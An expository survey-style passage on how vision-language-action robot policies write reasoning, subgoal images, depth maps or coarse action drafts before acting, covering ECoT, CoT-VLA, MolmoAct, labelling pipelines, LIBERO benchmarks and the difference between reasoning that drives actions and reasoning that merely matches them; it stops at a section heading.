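# Chain-of-thought and subtask prediction before action in robot policies

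## How learned robot policies produce actions, and what it means to reason first

A robot policy is a function that takes sensor data, usually one or more camera images, and an instruction in words, and returns a motor command. Engineers can write such a function by hand, but much recent research instead trains a neural network on recordings of people steering robot arms through small household tasks. Most of the resulting policies produce movements directly from images. Others first generate an intermediate result, such as a plan, the next step or the position of an object in the image. Researchers hope that a network that first identifies in words which of two cans the instruction refers to will then reach for the right one. This raises the questions of whether the extra text helps a robot with tasks unlike its training data, how much it slows the robot down, and whether the movement matches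 the words.

### Imitation, action tokens and action experts

The robot policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), a term from *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on Internet data to answer questions about images in text. Researchers then train it on robot data to output a movement in response to an image and an instruction.

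The training method is imitation, or behavioural cloning. A person drives the arm by remote control while a computer records the camera image and the arm's movement at every time step. One demonstration is therefore a list of pairs, each with an observation o and an action a, under a single instruction l. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible, which means minimising

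−Σ log p(a | o, l)

over all the pairs. Nothing in this sum measures whether the robot finishes the task. A policy can match the recorded movements closely and still drop the cup.

Starting from a vision-language model helps mainly in unfamiliar scenes. Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 matched its predecessor RT-1 on familiar tasks, but succeeded about twice as often as the two best baselines when objects, backgrounds or rooms were new. They also found that the web data gave the robot no new motions. RT-2 could infer that an energy drink suits a tired person, but it could pick up the can only because its robot data already included picking up cans.

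A language model outputs tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, one at a time, each conditioned on the ones before. RT-2's developers made such a model output movements by turning numbers into tokens. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the same approach in an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations. Each OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. For each number, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training values into 256 equal bins. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme movements from widening every bin. If the sideways movement per step spans 5 centimetres, for instance, each bin is about 0.2 millimetres wide. The language model's vocabulary had only 100 free slots, so the developers replaced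 its 256 least used tokens with the bins. Each movement takes seven tokens, and the training loss counts only those.

The network produces tokens one at a time, so the more tokens each command requires, the fewer commands the robot can receive per second (the control frequency). OpenVLA runs at about 6 Hz on a consumer graphics card. The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion parameters, ran at 1 to 3 Hz from a cloud service. Any text that a policy writes before its seven action tokens delays the command further.

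Other designs drop the action tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents OpenVLA-OFT, which replaces OpenVLA's output layer with a small four-layer network that outputs continuous numbers. Many current models attach an action expert, a separate network that starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into a smooth sequence of movements. The refinement is conditioned on the language model's internal states. π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1 all work this way, according to *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of delay in VLAs. These models are trained with a diffusion or flow matching loss, which still rewards imitation of the demonstrations.

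These models usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one call of the network. Wen and colleagues write K for the number of actions in the chunk and H for the number that the robot executes before it switches to a new one. With K = 10 and H = 5, the robot executes the first five actions, discards the rest, and switches to a chunk predicted from a newer image. At 20 commands per second, five actions last a quarter of a second, so the network needs to run only four times a second. Running the network less often than the arm moves leaves a reasoning policy some time to write out its reasoning.

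### Reasoning as an extra factor

Chain-of-thought is the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer. The usual intuition is that each step is easier to predict than the answer is directly. For arithmetic, there is also a theoretical argument that a transformer of fixed size cannot compute the answers to some problems directly but can reach them through a long enough chain. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) summarise this argument in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, but add that it reveals little about robots, whose tasks depend more on common sense about objects than on formal operations. Large language models will also often reason when prompted to, whereas VLAs generally have to learn to do so from training examples that contain reasoning text.

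Call that text r, the reasoning chain. A policy that writes r and then acts splits its prediction in two:

p(r, a | o, l) = p(r | o, l) · p(a | o, l, r)

The first factor is the probability of the chain given the image and the instruction. The second is the probability of the action given the image, the instruction and the chain. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any policy of this kind, regardless of how well it reasons.

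The equation does not force its second factor, p(a | o, l, r), to depend on r. The network still receives the image and the instruction, so it can learn p(a | o, l, r) = p(a | o, l) for every possible r. Such a policy writes fluent plans but moves exactly as it would without them. Training does not always penalise this. If the chain in a training example follows entirely from the image and the instruction, r adds no information about the action, and a policy that ignores r can reach the same action loss as one that uses it. For example, "pick up the mug" follows from a picture of an empty gripper over a mug and an instruction to fetch it. Using r can lower the action loss when the chain describes the recorded motion itself, such as "move left", because the text then narrows down an action that the image leaves open.

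Policies can learn to ignore an input. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted the instruction and found that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one set of simulated tasks barely changed. When they kept the scene but named a different object in the instruction, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to keep fetching the original object. These experiments tested instructions, not reasoning chains, but the same mechanism should apply to both. If the image predicts the demonstrated action well enough, training does little to make the network use the text.

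In the policies described so far, one network both writes r and acts on it. A hierarchical VLA instead uses a high-level policy to write r as a short language command and a low-level policy to turn that command into motion. If the low-level policy receives r instead of the original instruction, its factor becomes p(a | o, r), and r is the only text that names the goal. A low-level policy that ignores r then has less information about the task, although it can still infer the task from the image.

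### From RT-2's plans to embodied chain-of-thought

Writing before acting is nearly as old as the VLA. Brohan and colleagues trained a variant of RT-2 for a few hundred further steps on examples to which they had added a "Plan" field. For the instruction "I'm hungry", the target text was a plan to pick up a particular chocolate bar, followed by the action tokens. The variant could follow more indirect requests, such as finding the object that differs from all the others. Brohan and colleagues judged this by watching the robot and published no success rates for it, so the experiment shows only that one network can produce both plans and actions.

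*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses lower-level intermediate text, a "language motion" such as "move arm forward" or "close gripper". Pouring a cup and picking up a can are described differently, but they require the same motions until the object is in the gripper, so data from one task can help with the other. RT-H queries a single vision-language model twice per step, first for the motion and then, with the motion added to the input, for the action. A program derived the motion labels from the robot's recorded movements, keeping the dominant directions and dropping the small ones. This yielded more than 2,500 distinct phrases without human labelling.

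Belkhale and colleagues reported that RT-H outperformed RT-2 by 15% across a wide range of tasks. When a person overruled the robot in words, for example by replacing "move arm forward" with "move arm left", success on the same tasks was nearly perfect. RT-H takes longer to act because it runs two queries in sequence, which doubles the computation per step. They also identified a trade-off that applies to any intermediate text. A finer description gives the action step more guidance but is harder to predict.

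A few months later, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined the two levels and added a third. Their method, embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT), trains OpenVLA to write a plan and a motion phrase, as well as the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image. They argued that a robot needs text tied to what the camera shows as well as a breakdown of the task into steps. ECoT generates about 350 tokens per step, whereas OpenVLA needs seven.

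### The test beds

Most of the real-robot evidence comes from one inexpensive arm, the WidowX 250. *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) contains 60,096 recordings of this arm, made with a set-up that costs about $4,000. People drove the arm in 50,365 of them, and a randomised pick-and-place program produced the rest. The data cover 13 skills, including stacking, folding cloth and opening drawers, in 24 environments, many of them toy kitchens. After every 50 recordings, the operators moved the cameras, swapped the objects and shifted the workspace. They set up each scene to allow many tasks, so that a policy had to use the instruction rather than guess the task from the picture. Studies of reasoning train on these data and then test the arm on unseen objects, unfamiliar instructions and spatial relations.

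The standard simulation benchmark is LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots learn one task after another, but VLA researchers mostly use it as an ordinary imitation test. Four of its suites have ten tasks each. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows from the task files that these suites differ in how much they depend on language.

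| Suite | What the tasks look like | What the instruction must supply |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls in the scene | Which bowl |
| LIBERO-Object | Put one object in a basket, a different object in each task | Which object |
| LIBERO-Goal | Ten different goals with the same objects in the same places | The goal itself |
| LIBERO-Long | Longer tasks, mostly with two or more parts | Little, since the scene fixes the task |

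The last column describes what each suite requires, but a particular policy may have learned something else. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's performance dropped most on the long suite, where language matters least according to that column. The remaining 90 short tasks form LIBERO-90. Liu and colleagues intended them as pretraining data, and Chen and colleagues use them to compare reasoning methods, with shifted starting positions and added distracting objects.

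LIBERO's fixed scenes reward memorisation, and Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus to expose it. They vary the layout of objects, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the noise in the image. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera view changed and to 6.6% when the starting pose changed. Newer models have closed much of that gap. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the variations, against 98.2% in the original settings, and puts π0.5 only 2.1 points behind. A reasoning method therefore has to beat strong competitors to stand out on LIBERO-Plus.

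VLABench, another simulated benchmark, tests understanding more directly. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes one track that stays close to the training data and others that require transfer to new object categories, common-sense inference, indirect instructions or unfamiliar textures. Reasoning in words should help most on tasks like these.

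In LIBERO, objects stay still while the policy computes. As Wen and colleagues point out, a slow policy therefore takes longer to finish, but the delay does not directly affect whether it succeeds. A reasoning policy that writes hundreds of tokens before each movement can score as well there as one that acts instantly, but would still miss a mug on a moving tray.

### Dependence, alignment and faithfulness

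Whether a robot's reasoning "matches" its behaviour can mean three things. Suppose a kitchen robot with a mug and a plate in front of it is told to clear the table. Its reasoning chain reads "the mug is empty, so pick up the mug", and the arm moves.

Causal dependence concerns whether the chain of thought affects the robot's action. Testing it requires an intervention, such as changing "mug" to "plate" in the chain while keeping the image and instruction the same, then letting the robot continue. If the arm now goes to the plate, the action depends on the chain. Trinh and colleagues contrast this with the possibility that the chain only restates what the image already determines. Repeatedly observing robots write "mug" and then take the mug cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that behavior.

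Plan-action alignment means that the outcome of the robot's movement matches its written plan. If the plan is to pick up the mug and the arm knocks it over or grasps the plate instead, alignment has failed, even if the text did steer the arm. In an example from *Do What You Say* (2025), by Wu, Li and colleagues, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the gripper took the cream cheese. They trace the problem to the training objective. A reasoning VLA minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for predicting the text and one for predicting the recorded action, and neither measures the outcome of the movement. Alignment can also occur when the action doesn't depend on the text. A robot that always takes the mug first, whatever its chain contains, looks aligned whenever the chain names the mug.

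Faithful reasoning is a stricter standard because the chain has to reflect what actually produced the action. If the mug stood on the left in nearly every demonstration, the arm may have learned to start on the left. In that case, "the mug is empty" is a false explanation of the movement, even though the robot did what the chain announced and changing the noun might have redirected it. Putting a full mug in the same place would help to reveal this. The example is plausible because Fei and colleagues found that several VLAs rely on remembered positions more than on recognising the object. So an action's dependence on the chain does not prove that the chain is faithful. Dependence is not strictly required either, because a chain could in principle accurately report a computation that it does not influence.

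The literature does not distinguish faithfulness from plan-action alignment. Wu and colleagues call the mismatch they study a gap in "embodied CoT faithfulness", by analogy with research on language models, where faithfulness concerns the process behind an answer. But their definition compares the plan with the physical outcome, so it measures plan-action alignment. An improvement on this measure means that the robot more often does what it wrote, but does not show why.

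## What robot policies produce before they act

What a robot policy produces before acting determines whether a person can read its plan and check that the robot followed it. ECoT policies write text that includes pixel coordinates. Other policies generate an image of the near future, a depth map, a rough draft of the movement, or a few vectors that no person can interpret. The main arguments for each of these alternatives are that a sentence can describe little of a movement and that text takes longer to generate.

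### The fields of an ECoT chain

The chain that Zawalski and colleagues designed has six fields, always in the same order.

TASK restates the instruction, which matters most when the instruction identifies an object indirectly. In one example, the policy correctly restated "the leftmost object" as a pink toy.

PLAN lists the steps of the task. A network can often predict this list from the instruction alone, because moving an object nearly always means reaching it, grasping it, carrying it and letting go.

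SUBTASK names the step to carry out now. The network needs the image to predict it, because the correct step depends on whether the object is still on the table or already in the gripper.

MOVE is a short phrase such as "move left", similar to RT-H's language motions. It describes the arm's direction over the next four time steps, so the network has to relate the gripper's position to the target's position. The policy also writes a one-sentence justification before SUBTASK and another before MOVE.

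GRIPPER gives the pixel position of the robot's hand. OBJECTS lists the visible objects, each with a bounding box (four numbers that define a rectangle around the object). Training penalizes wrong coordinates, so the network must learn to locate the hand and the objects in the image to predict these two fields well. Zawalski and colleagues wanted the policy to "look carefully" as well as think carefully.

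The semantic fields come before the pixel-level ones because the network generates text from left to right, and each field becomes an input to the next. Once the chain contains "move to the cup", the network only has to locate the cup, not work out what the whole task requires. Zawalski and colleagues chose the order by intuition and left a systematic comparison to future work. They tested one variant with the object boxes straight after the plan, which succeeded in 60% of 106 trials, against 69% for the original. This is weak evidence about order because the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the variant also reused its boxes for several steps and predicted four future gripper positions.

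### From instruction to action

Zawalski and colleagues include a chain that their policy generated during the task of putting a mushroom in a white cup, after the robot had picked up the mushroom. The table shows the chain, slightly shortened.

| Field | What the policy wrote | What the network had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| TASK | Put the mushroom in the white cup | Which objects the instruction means |
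| PLAN | Reach the mushroom, pick it up, go to the cup, put it in | The usual steps of such a task |
| SUBTASK | Move to the cup, since the mushroom is picked up | That the gripper holds the mushroom |
| MOVE | Move down, since the cup is below the arm | Where the cup is relative to the gripper |
| GRIPPER | [111, 61] | Where the robot's hand is in the image |
| OBJECTS | White cup [124, 25, 176, 113]; a wooden table, listed twice | Where each object is in the image |

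The seven action tokens follow. If they match MOVE, the vertical position value lowers the gripper, the other position and rotation values are near zero, and the last value keeps the fingers closed. In the simplest version of the method, the robot makes this small movement, takes a new image and generates a whole new chain.

MOVE was wrong in this case, according to a person watching the robot, who objected that the cup was in front of the gripper, not below it. The coordinates in the chain also suggest that "below" is wrong. If the first number in each pair is the horizontal position, the cup's box is 52 pixels wide and 88 high, a plausible shape for a tall cup. The gripper is then 13 pixels to the left of the box and roughly level with its middle. But the network writes MOVE before GRIPPER and OBJECTS, so it could not use the written coordinates to correct the phrase. The action tokens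 come last and can depend on both the wrong phrase and the coordinates, so reading the chain does not show which of them determined the movement.

ECoT generates roughly 350 tokens per step, and all but seven are reasoning. Coordinates make up a good part of that reasoning. The underlying language model, Llama 2, splits numbers into single digits, so the cup's bounding box takes eleven tokens for its digits, plus brackets and commas. Each of the two entries for the table takes nearly as many and contributes little to the task.

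Because the chain is ordinary text, a person can correct it without touching the robot's controls. Zawalski and colleagues let an operator interrupt the robot with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the chain to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the corrected chain for five steps.

### Images and paths instead of words

"Move right" could mean a movement of two centimetres or twenty. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *MolmoAct* that describing a three-dimensional path in language loses much of its spatial and temporal information. One response is to have the policy produce a picture instead of text.

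Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-VLA*, trained a policy with 7 billion parameters to generate a subgoal image, which shows what the camera should see a little later. The policy then produces a chunk of ten actions that should lead there. With s for the camera image, l for the instruction and n for the number of frames to look ahead, the two steps are

ŝ(t+n) ~ p(s(t+n) | s(t), l)

a(t), …, a(t+m) ~ p(a(t), …, a(t+m) | s(t), l, ŝ(t+n))

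This is the same split as for a written chain, with an image in place of r.

The main argument for images is that training data is easier to get. The later frames of a recorded demonstration serve as its subgoal images, so nobody has to label them. The first step, predicting the image, also needs no record of an arm's movements, so Zhao and colleagues could train it on videos of people cooking and handling objects as well as on robot data. The second step, predicting the actions, relies on robot data alone.

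To test how much image quality matters, Zhao and colleagues ran the policy on two unfamiliar tasks, using either the subgoal images it generated or real images from a demonstration. With real images, success rose from one attempt in five to three in five on one task, and from none to two in five on the other. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the policy can act on a good image and mainly has trouble generating one. They acknowledge that it struggles to generate subgoals for situations unlike its training data, where reasoning ought to help most.

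CoT-VLA's other results are mixed. Adding the image step improved the policy's performance on two LIBERO suites. On a real WidowX arm, CoT-VLA did better than OpenVLA with objects in new positions (60% against 45%) and with unseen instructions (50% against 40%). It did worse in cluttered scenes (65% against 75%) and when it had to choose the object named in the instruction (70% against 75%). Each figure comes from ten trials. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to failed grasps caused by action chunking, not to bad images. CoT-VLA and OpenVLA differ in their underlying models and in how they produce actions, so comparing them doesn't show how much the image step contributed.

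A generated image can also show something impossible. *FlowVLA* (2025) attributes implausible predictions to models that generate the next frame's appearance directly, without first predicting how things move. Its policy therefore predicts motion before generating the future image. In *dVLA* (2025), a single diffusion model generates a subgoal image, written reasoning and the action together. The paper reports that the predicted images also match the real outcomes of unsafe actions, so images of bad outcomes could serve as warnings rather than goals.

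Lee and colleagues take another route and keep only the geometry. They point out that most vision-language models learn from colour images alone and are poor at judging distance. MolmoAct therefore begins by generating 100 tokens that encode a depth map, choosing each from 128 learned codes. Its images measure 320 by 320 pixels, which works out at one token for every patch of 32 by 32 pixels. It then generates a "visual reasoning trace", a path of one to five points in the image. The path starts at the gripper's current position and ends where the gripper should be when the task is complete. The action comes last. With d for the depth tokens, τ for the path, I for the image and T for the instruction, the model is

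p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) · p(τ | I, T, d) · p(a | I, T, d, τ)

The path gives precise positions but only coarse timing. Its five points are spread evenly over the rest of the task, so opening a cupboard, taking out a cup and bringing it back are all reduced to four straight lines. As the task nears its end, the five points cover a much shorter movement in more detail.

MolmoAct averaged an 86.6% success rate across the four LIBERO suites, against 85.5% for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. The gap was wider on the long suite, at 77.2% against 60.2%. The two models also differ in training data and architecture, so this comparison does not show how much MolmoAct's depth map and path contribute.

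A person can steer MolmoAct by drawing a path on the camera image. Lee and colleagues trained this ability on a separate set of 10.5 million examples, as many as they used for the full reasoning sequence. They tested it with two bowls and an ambiguous instruction to pick up "the bowl". Drawn paths reached a success rate of 75%, 33 percentage points higher than free-form corrections in conversational language, with 15 trials per condition. When given a drawn path, the model outputs an action directly from the marked image, without generating depth tokens or a path of its own. The experiment therefore shows that the robot can follow a path someone draws, but not that its actions depend on the paths it generates itself.

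### Movements and vectors instead of text

*ACoT-VLA* (2026) argues that images have the same drawback as text. Both describe the world the robot perceives, so the policy still has to translate them into movements. The paper proposes reasoning in movements instead. Its policy builds on π0.5 and adds a small network that drafts a coarse reference sequence of 15 actions, one for every second time step, covering about 30 steps. The action expert then uses this draft to produce ten actions at full resolution. A second module adds a compact summary of the language model's internal states, which people cannot read.

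During training, the action expert receives the coarse sequence from the demonstration, not the draft. With these settings, that sequence contains about half of the ten actions the expert must predict. A written plan such as "move to the cup" rarely contains that much information about the action, so this expert has far more to gain from using its intermediate than an expert given such a plan. But when the robot runs, only the draft is available, and the expert has not learned to handle the draft's mistakes.

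The measured gains are small. Over 2,000 attempts on LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time. Adding the coarse sequence raised this to 98.3%, adding the internal summary raised it to 98.1%, and adding both raised it to 98.5%. Using both modules instead of one gained only four to eight successful attempts, too few to show that they complement each other. On LIBERO-Plus, which leaves more room for improvement, the policy still scored only 86.6%, against 85.7% for π0.5. It did better than π0.5 when the robot started from a different pose (82.6% against 79.4%) or the instruction was reworded (87.5% against 83.3%). It did worse when the camera moved (72.6% against 75.8%), and a draft of the movement does not help a robot that has misjudged where things are. On real robots, the policy averaged 66.7% over three kinds of task, against 61.0% for π0.5.

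Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VisualThink-VLA* that a written chain of thought takes too long to generate, and that much of it is irrelevant to the next movement and can disturb the prediction of the action. They object in the same way to giving a policy every available visual cue at once. Their system instead gives a frozen OpenVLA model a few compact vectors of visual evidence.

Gao and colleagues began with six types of evidence: object location, edges, recent motion, the spatial relation named in the instruction, depth, and region outlines. They dropped depth and region outlines because the system rarely selected them and they added little. MolmoAct treats depth as essential, but it represents depth with 100 tokens, while Gao and colleagues compress it into one small vector. The apparent conflict may therefore reflect the format more than the value of depth.

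At each step, a small network called a router chooses among the four remaining types. In tests on a real arm, it selected an average of 1.83 types per step. Object location dominated while the arm approached, and motion became more important at the grasp. Another module converts the selected vectors into internal states that the policy reads before it outputs an action.

Gao and colleagues also gave the policy its evidence as text, a rare comparison of formats within one system. Average success was 75.6% with no added evidence, 87.2% with evidence as text and 90.1% with the selected vectors. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the evidence, and the vectors' larger advantage was speed. These averages need some caution because they include recorded datasets such as BridgeData V2, where no robot moves in response to the policy, and Gao and colleagues do not explain what counts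 as success on them.

### Comparing the formats

| Format | Can a person read it? | Can a person edit it? | Spatial detail | What it takes to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT: text | Yes | Yes, in words | Pixel positions and boxes, no depth | About 350 tokens per step, including the action |
| CoT-VLA: subgoal image | Yes | With difficulty, although a real image can replace it | The whole scene at 256 × 256 pixels | 256 image tokens per ten actions |
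| MolmoAct: depth and path | Yes, after conversion to a depth map and a line | A person can draw a path, but as a separate input | Coarse depth and up to five points of the path | About 100 depth tokens plus the path |
| ACoT-VLA: coarse actions | Partly, by plotting the movement | In principle, by changing the numbers | The movement itself, without the objects | 15 coarse actions from a small extra network |
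| VisualThink-VLA: vectors | Only which types of evidence it selected | Only by switching types on or off | Compressed cues about location, edges, motion and relations | No text, but other models must extract the evidence |

Text produced before an action can make a failure easier to diagnose. In one of Zawalski and colleagues' failed trials, the robot was told to pick up the screwdriver but reached for the hammer. Its chain of thought included a box around the hammer labelled as a screwdriver, so the cause was easy to find. A subgoal image of the same mistake would show the hammer in the gripper, and a drawn path would lead to the hammer, but neither would reveal whether the network had confused the two tools or misunderstood the instruction. A plotted sequence of coarse actions would show even less, because it contains no objects. However, a clear explanation in the text may be wrong. Zawalski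 and colleagues warn that a policy could write one plan and then deviate from it, although they found that chains and actions often matched.

Each form of output also has trade-offs when a person edits it. Most people can write "the cup is in front of the gripper", but few can paint a realistic picture of the scene three seconds from now. A drawn line is better than either for correcting an exact place, though it cannot express a description such as "the one that is not yellow". Lee and colleagues note that words, by comparison, are ambiguous about distances and endpoints.

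The token counts reflect action chunking as well as format. CoT-VLA generates 256 image tokens for every ten actions, or about 26 per action. In its LIBERO tests, MolmoAct executes eight actions for each round of reasoning, so it generates about 13 depth tokens per action, plus those for the path. ECoT writes its 350 tokens for a single action. If an ECoT policy executed ten actions per chain, it would generate about 35 reasoning tokens per action, not far from CoT-VLA's 26, but the robot would act for longer on an old plan. Zhao and colleagues report that generating the image makes CoT-VLA seven times slower on average, even with chunks of ten. VisualThink-VLA generates no text, but its evidence vectors depend on the current camera image, so a running robot still has to obtain them from other models.

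### Chains that vary with the situation

Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that their policy writes all six fields in the same order for every task. A robot carrying a carrot across an empty table writes the same fields as one choosing between tools in a cluttered drawer. They suggest that future work could train a policy to write only the fields that the situation requires.

VisualThink-VLA's router makes a similar choice, but it selects vectors instead of sentences. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) vary the amount of reasoning instead of its type. They observe that most of the scene stays the same between steps, so a policy that regenerates its whole depth map repeats nearly identical work. Their reasoning variant, MolmoAct2-Think, generates new depth tokens only for the parts of the image that have changed. It still reasons about depth at every step, even when depth is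 not what makes the step difficult.

*VLA-Thinker* (2026) lets the model call a visual tool partway through its reasoning and continue with the result. In a text-only chain, the network encodes the image once and reasons from that fixed encoding, which limits its ability to resolve details that the encoding did not capture clearly. With the tool, the length and content of the chain can depend on the scene, but the policy has to recognise when it needs another look. It may never call the tool if it confidently mistakes a hammer for a screwdriver.

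## Labelling robot demonstrations with reasoning, and which labels help

Recorded demonstrations contain no reasoning, so someone has to add it before a policy can learn to produce it. For π0.5, people labelled the subtasks by hand. Zawalski and colleagues consider human labels the gold standard but impractical for datasets with millions of time steps, so they generated theirs with existing models and geometric calculations. How much a policy gains from reasoning depends largely on these labels, and some kinds of label make the policy worse.

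### The ECoT pipeline

The pipeline first sends an image to Prismatic-7B, the vision-language model on which OpenVLA is based, with a prompt containing the robot's task and a request to describe the objects and their relative positions. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in free text, then receives the instruction and the description as one string. It returns bounding boxes, each linked to a phrase in the string, with one confidence score for the box and another for the match to the phrase. The pipeline keeps boxes with a box score above 0.3 and a phrase score above 0.2, and enters them in the OBJECTS field.

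A program fills in the MOVE field, without a neural network, by comparing the robot's state at each time step with its state four steps later. It checks six quantities: position along three axes, tilt, rotation and gripper opening. If a quantity changes by more than 0.03, the program adds the matching phrase, such as "left" or "close gripper". Each quantity can increase, decrease or stay within the threshold, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible labels. If none passes the threshold, the label is "stop".

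Nine of these labels cover three quarters of the steps, and only 54 each cover more than 0.1%. "Stop" accounts for 26.9%, "close gripper" for 10.8% and "open gripper" for 7.2%, so for almost half of the steps the label gives no direction for the arm. The chain can also contain "stop" while the recorded action contains a small movement, because every change can stay below the threshold for four steps during a slow approach to an object.

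For the GRIPPER field, the pipeline has to find the robot's hand in the image without knowing where the camera stood. OWLv2, an object detector, and SAM, a model that outlines objects, locate the gripper in the images. The robot's own record supplies its position in three dimensions at the same moments. A 3 × 4 projection matrix P relates the two:

λ · (u, v, 1) = P · (X, Y, Z, 1)

Here X, Y and Z are the gripper's position in space, u and v are its pixel coordinates, and λ is a scaling factor that grows with distance from the camera. The RANSAC algorithm repeatedly fits P to small random samples of points and keeps the version that agrees with the most points, so a few false detections have little effect. The pipeline then uses the projected positions as labels instead of the raw detections. It fits a separate P for every recording, which suits BridgeData V2, whose operators often moved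 the cameras.

Gemini 1.0, a large language model from Google, writes the remaining text: the restated task, the plan, the current subtask, and the reasons for the subtask and the movement. It receives the instruction, a description of the scene and the movement labels for the whole recording, and returns text for every time step. Zawalski and colleagues processed all of BridgeData V2, more than 2.5 million time steps, in seven days.

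Policies trained on these labels reproduce some of their mistakes. Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA on the same labels and published some of the resulting reasoning chains. Several list "the robot task" as a visible object, with a bounding box. The phrase probably comes from the Prismatic prompt, which begins with those words. Another chain is full of stray asterisks, which may come from the Markdown formatting requested in the Gemini prompt. The policy's instruction there was to put a red pepper in a yellow basket, but it planned to grasp the basket.

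A policy can write reasoning chains for robots that have no reasoning labels of their own. Zawalski and colleagues continued training OpenVLA on its original mix of 27 datasets, adding reasoning only to BridgeData V2, about 13% of the data. When prompted with the first word of a chain, the policy also wrote chains for robots without labels and recognised their grippers and nearby objects. In simulated tests of one of those robots, however, the chains contained more errors than on real images, and the policy did no better overall than OpenVLA without reasoning.

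### Reasons written after the movement

Zawalski and colleagues told Gemini that the robot had completed the task, gave it the movement label for each step, and asked for reasoning that justified each action and was consistent with the recorded movements. Gemini received no images, only a written description of the scene. When its reasoning for a step places an object to the left of the gripper, it may therefore be inferring this from the label "move left".

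This may explain the error in the mushroom example, where the policy justified a downward move by saying the cup was below the arm when it was in front of it. If Gemini is given "move down" and the cup is the next target, "the cup is below the arm" is the obvious reason to give, whether or not it is true. A policy trained on many such examples learns to give reasons that match the direction of the move, with less training pressure to make them match the image.

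The reason a policy gives can fail to fit even its own movement. Ganai and colleagues also trained a policy on LIBERO, with labels from two other models, Llama 2 and Molmo. Told to open the top drawer of a cabinet, the policy chose to move down and left, towards the bottom drawer. Its stated reason was that the cabinet was above the arm, which supports neither moving down nor choosing the bottom drawer.

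In the notation used earlier, the labels come from p(r | o, l, a), because Gemini is given the recorded action, whereas the policy has to learn p(r | o, l). Text that describes the recorded movement can lower the action loss in training, but when the robot runs, the policy has to predict that text without the action. Suppose demonstrators pass a pot sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The label always names the side they chose, but the policy has to predict a side from the image alone, and any error in that prediction carries over to the action.

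Hindsight labels also don't record why the operator moved the arm as they did. ECoT is not the only work that uses them. For a set of navigation tasks, Ganai and colleagues gave a vision-language model an image with the correct path drawn on it and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They told the model not to mention the path, because later readers would not see it. The resulting text reads as if the model had worked out the path it was given.

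### A corpus of nearly a million recordings

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, a 2026 paper from a team led by Xiaomi Robotics, describes what it calls the largest embodied chain-of-thought dataset to date, with 978,743 recordings, 226.3 million time steps and 2,592.5 hours. AgiBot World, a dataset of two-armed robots, supplies 78% of the recordings and about 91% of the time steps. The team gave it a weight of about 52% in training so that it would not dominate the four smaller sources, which include BridgeData V2.

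The labels fall into four groups. Understanding labels contain the goal. Grounding labels contain boxes around the visible objects in each camera's view. Planning labels contain the list of subtasks, the current subtask and a justification for it. Acting labels describe the next movement and contain the gripper's position in the image and a point trajectory, the path the gripper will take across the image over the next moments.

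To make the plan, a program first marks possible subtask boundaries where the gripper opens or closes, the arm pauses, or the arm changes from approaching an object to handling it. Qwen3.5-397B, a large vision-language model, then receives the instruction, selected images and these boundaries, and writes the goal and subtasks once for the whole recording. Every frame in a segment gets the same subtask. This keeps the plan from changing from frame to frame and takes less computation than querying the model for each one.

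One LIBERO label shows the level of detail. The task is to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, and the plan has six steps. At the start, the subtask is to approach the stove knob, and the movement text reads "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open". The gripper is at (508, 234), on a scale where the image is 1,000 units wide and high. The point trajectory lists ten future positions in a straight line to the left, ending at (453, 234). Apart from the missing depth, the trajectory is almost the action in image coordinates.

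| Label | ECoT pipeline (2024) | Xiaomi corpus (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and subtask | Gemini 1.0, from text and movement labels | Qwen3.5-397B, from selected images and proposed segments |
| Movement | Directions over the next four steps | Directions with distances, cut off where the subtask ends |
| Gripper position | Projection fitted to detections in each recording | Projection through a calibrated camera, left out if invalid |
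| Future path | None in the standard chain | Several future gripper positions |
| Object boxes | Grounding DINO | LLMDet, only on some frames |

For the last row, the Xiaomi team labelled only key frames or frames at a fixed interval, because a detector that processes each frame independently can draw noticeably different boxes in two nearly identical images. They also omitted boxes that the detector could not place reliably. They consider a missing box less harmful than an inconsistent one. They also removed gripper positions that jumped unrealistically between neighbouring frames.

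### Which fields help

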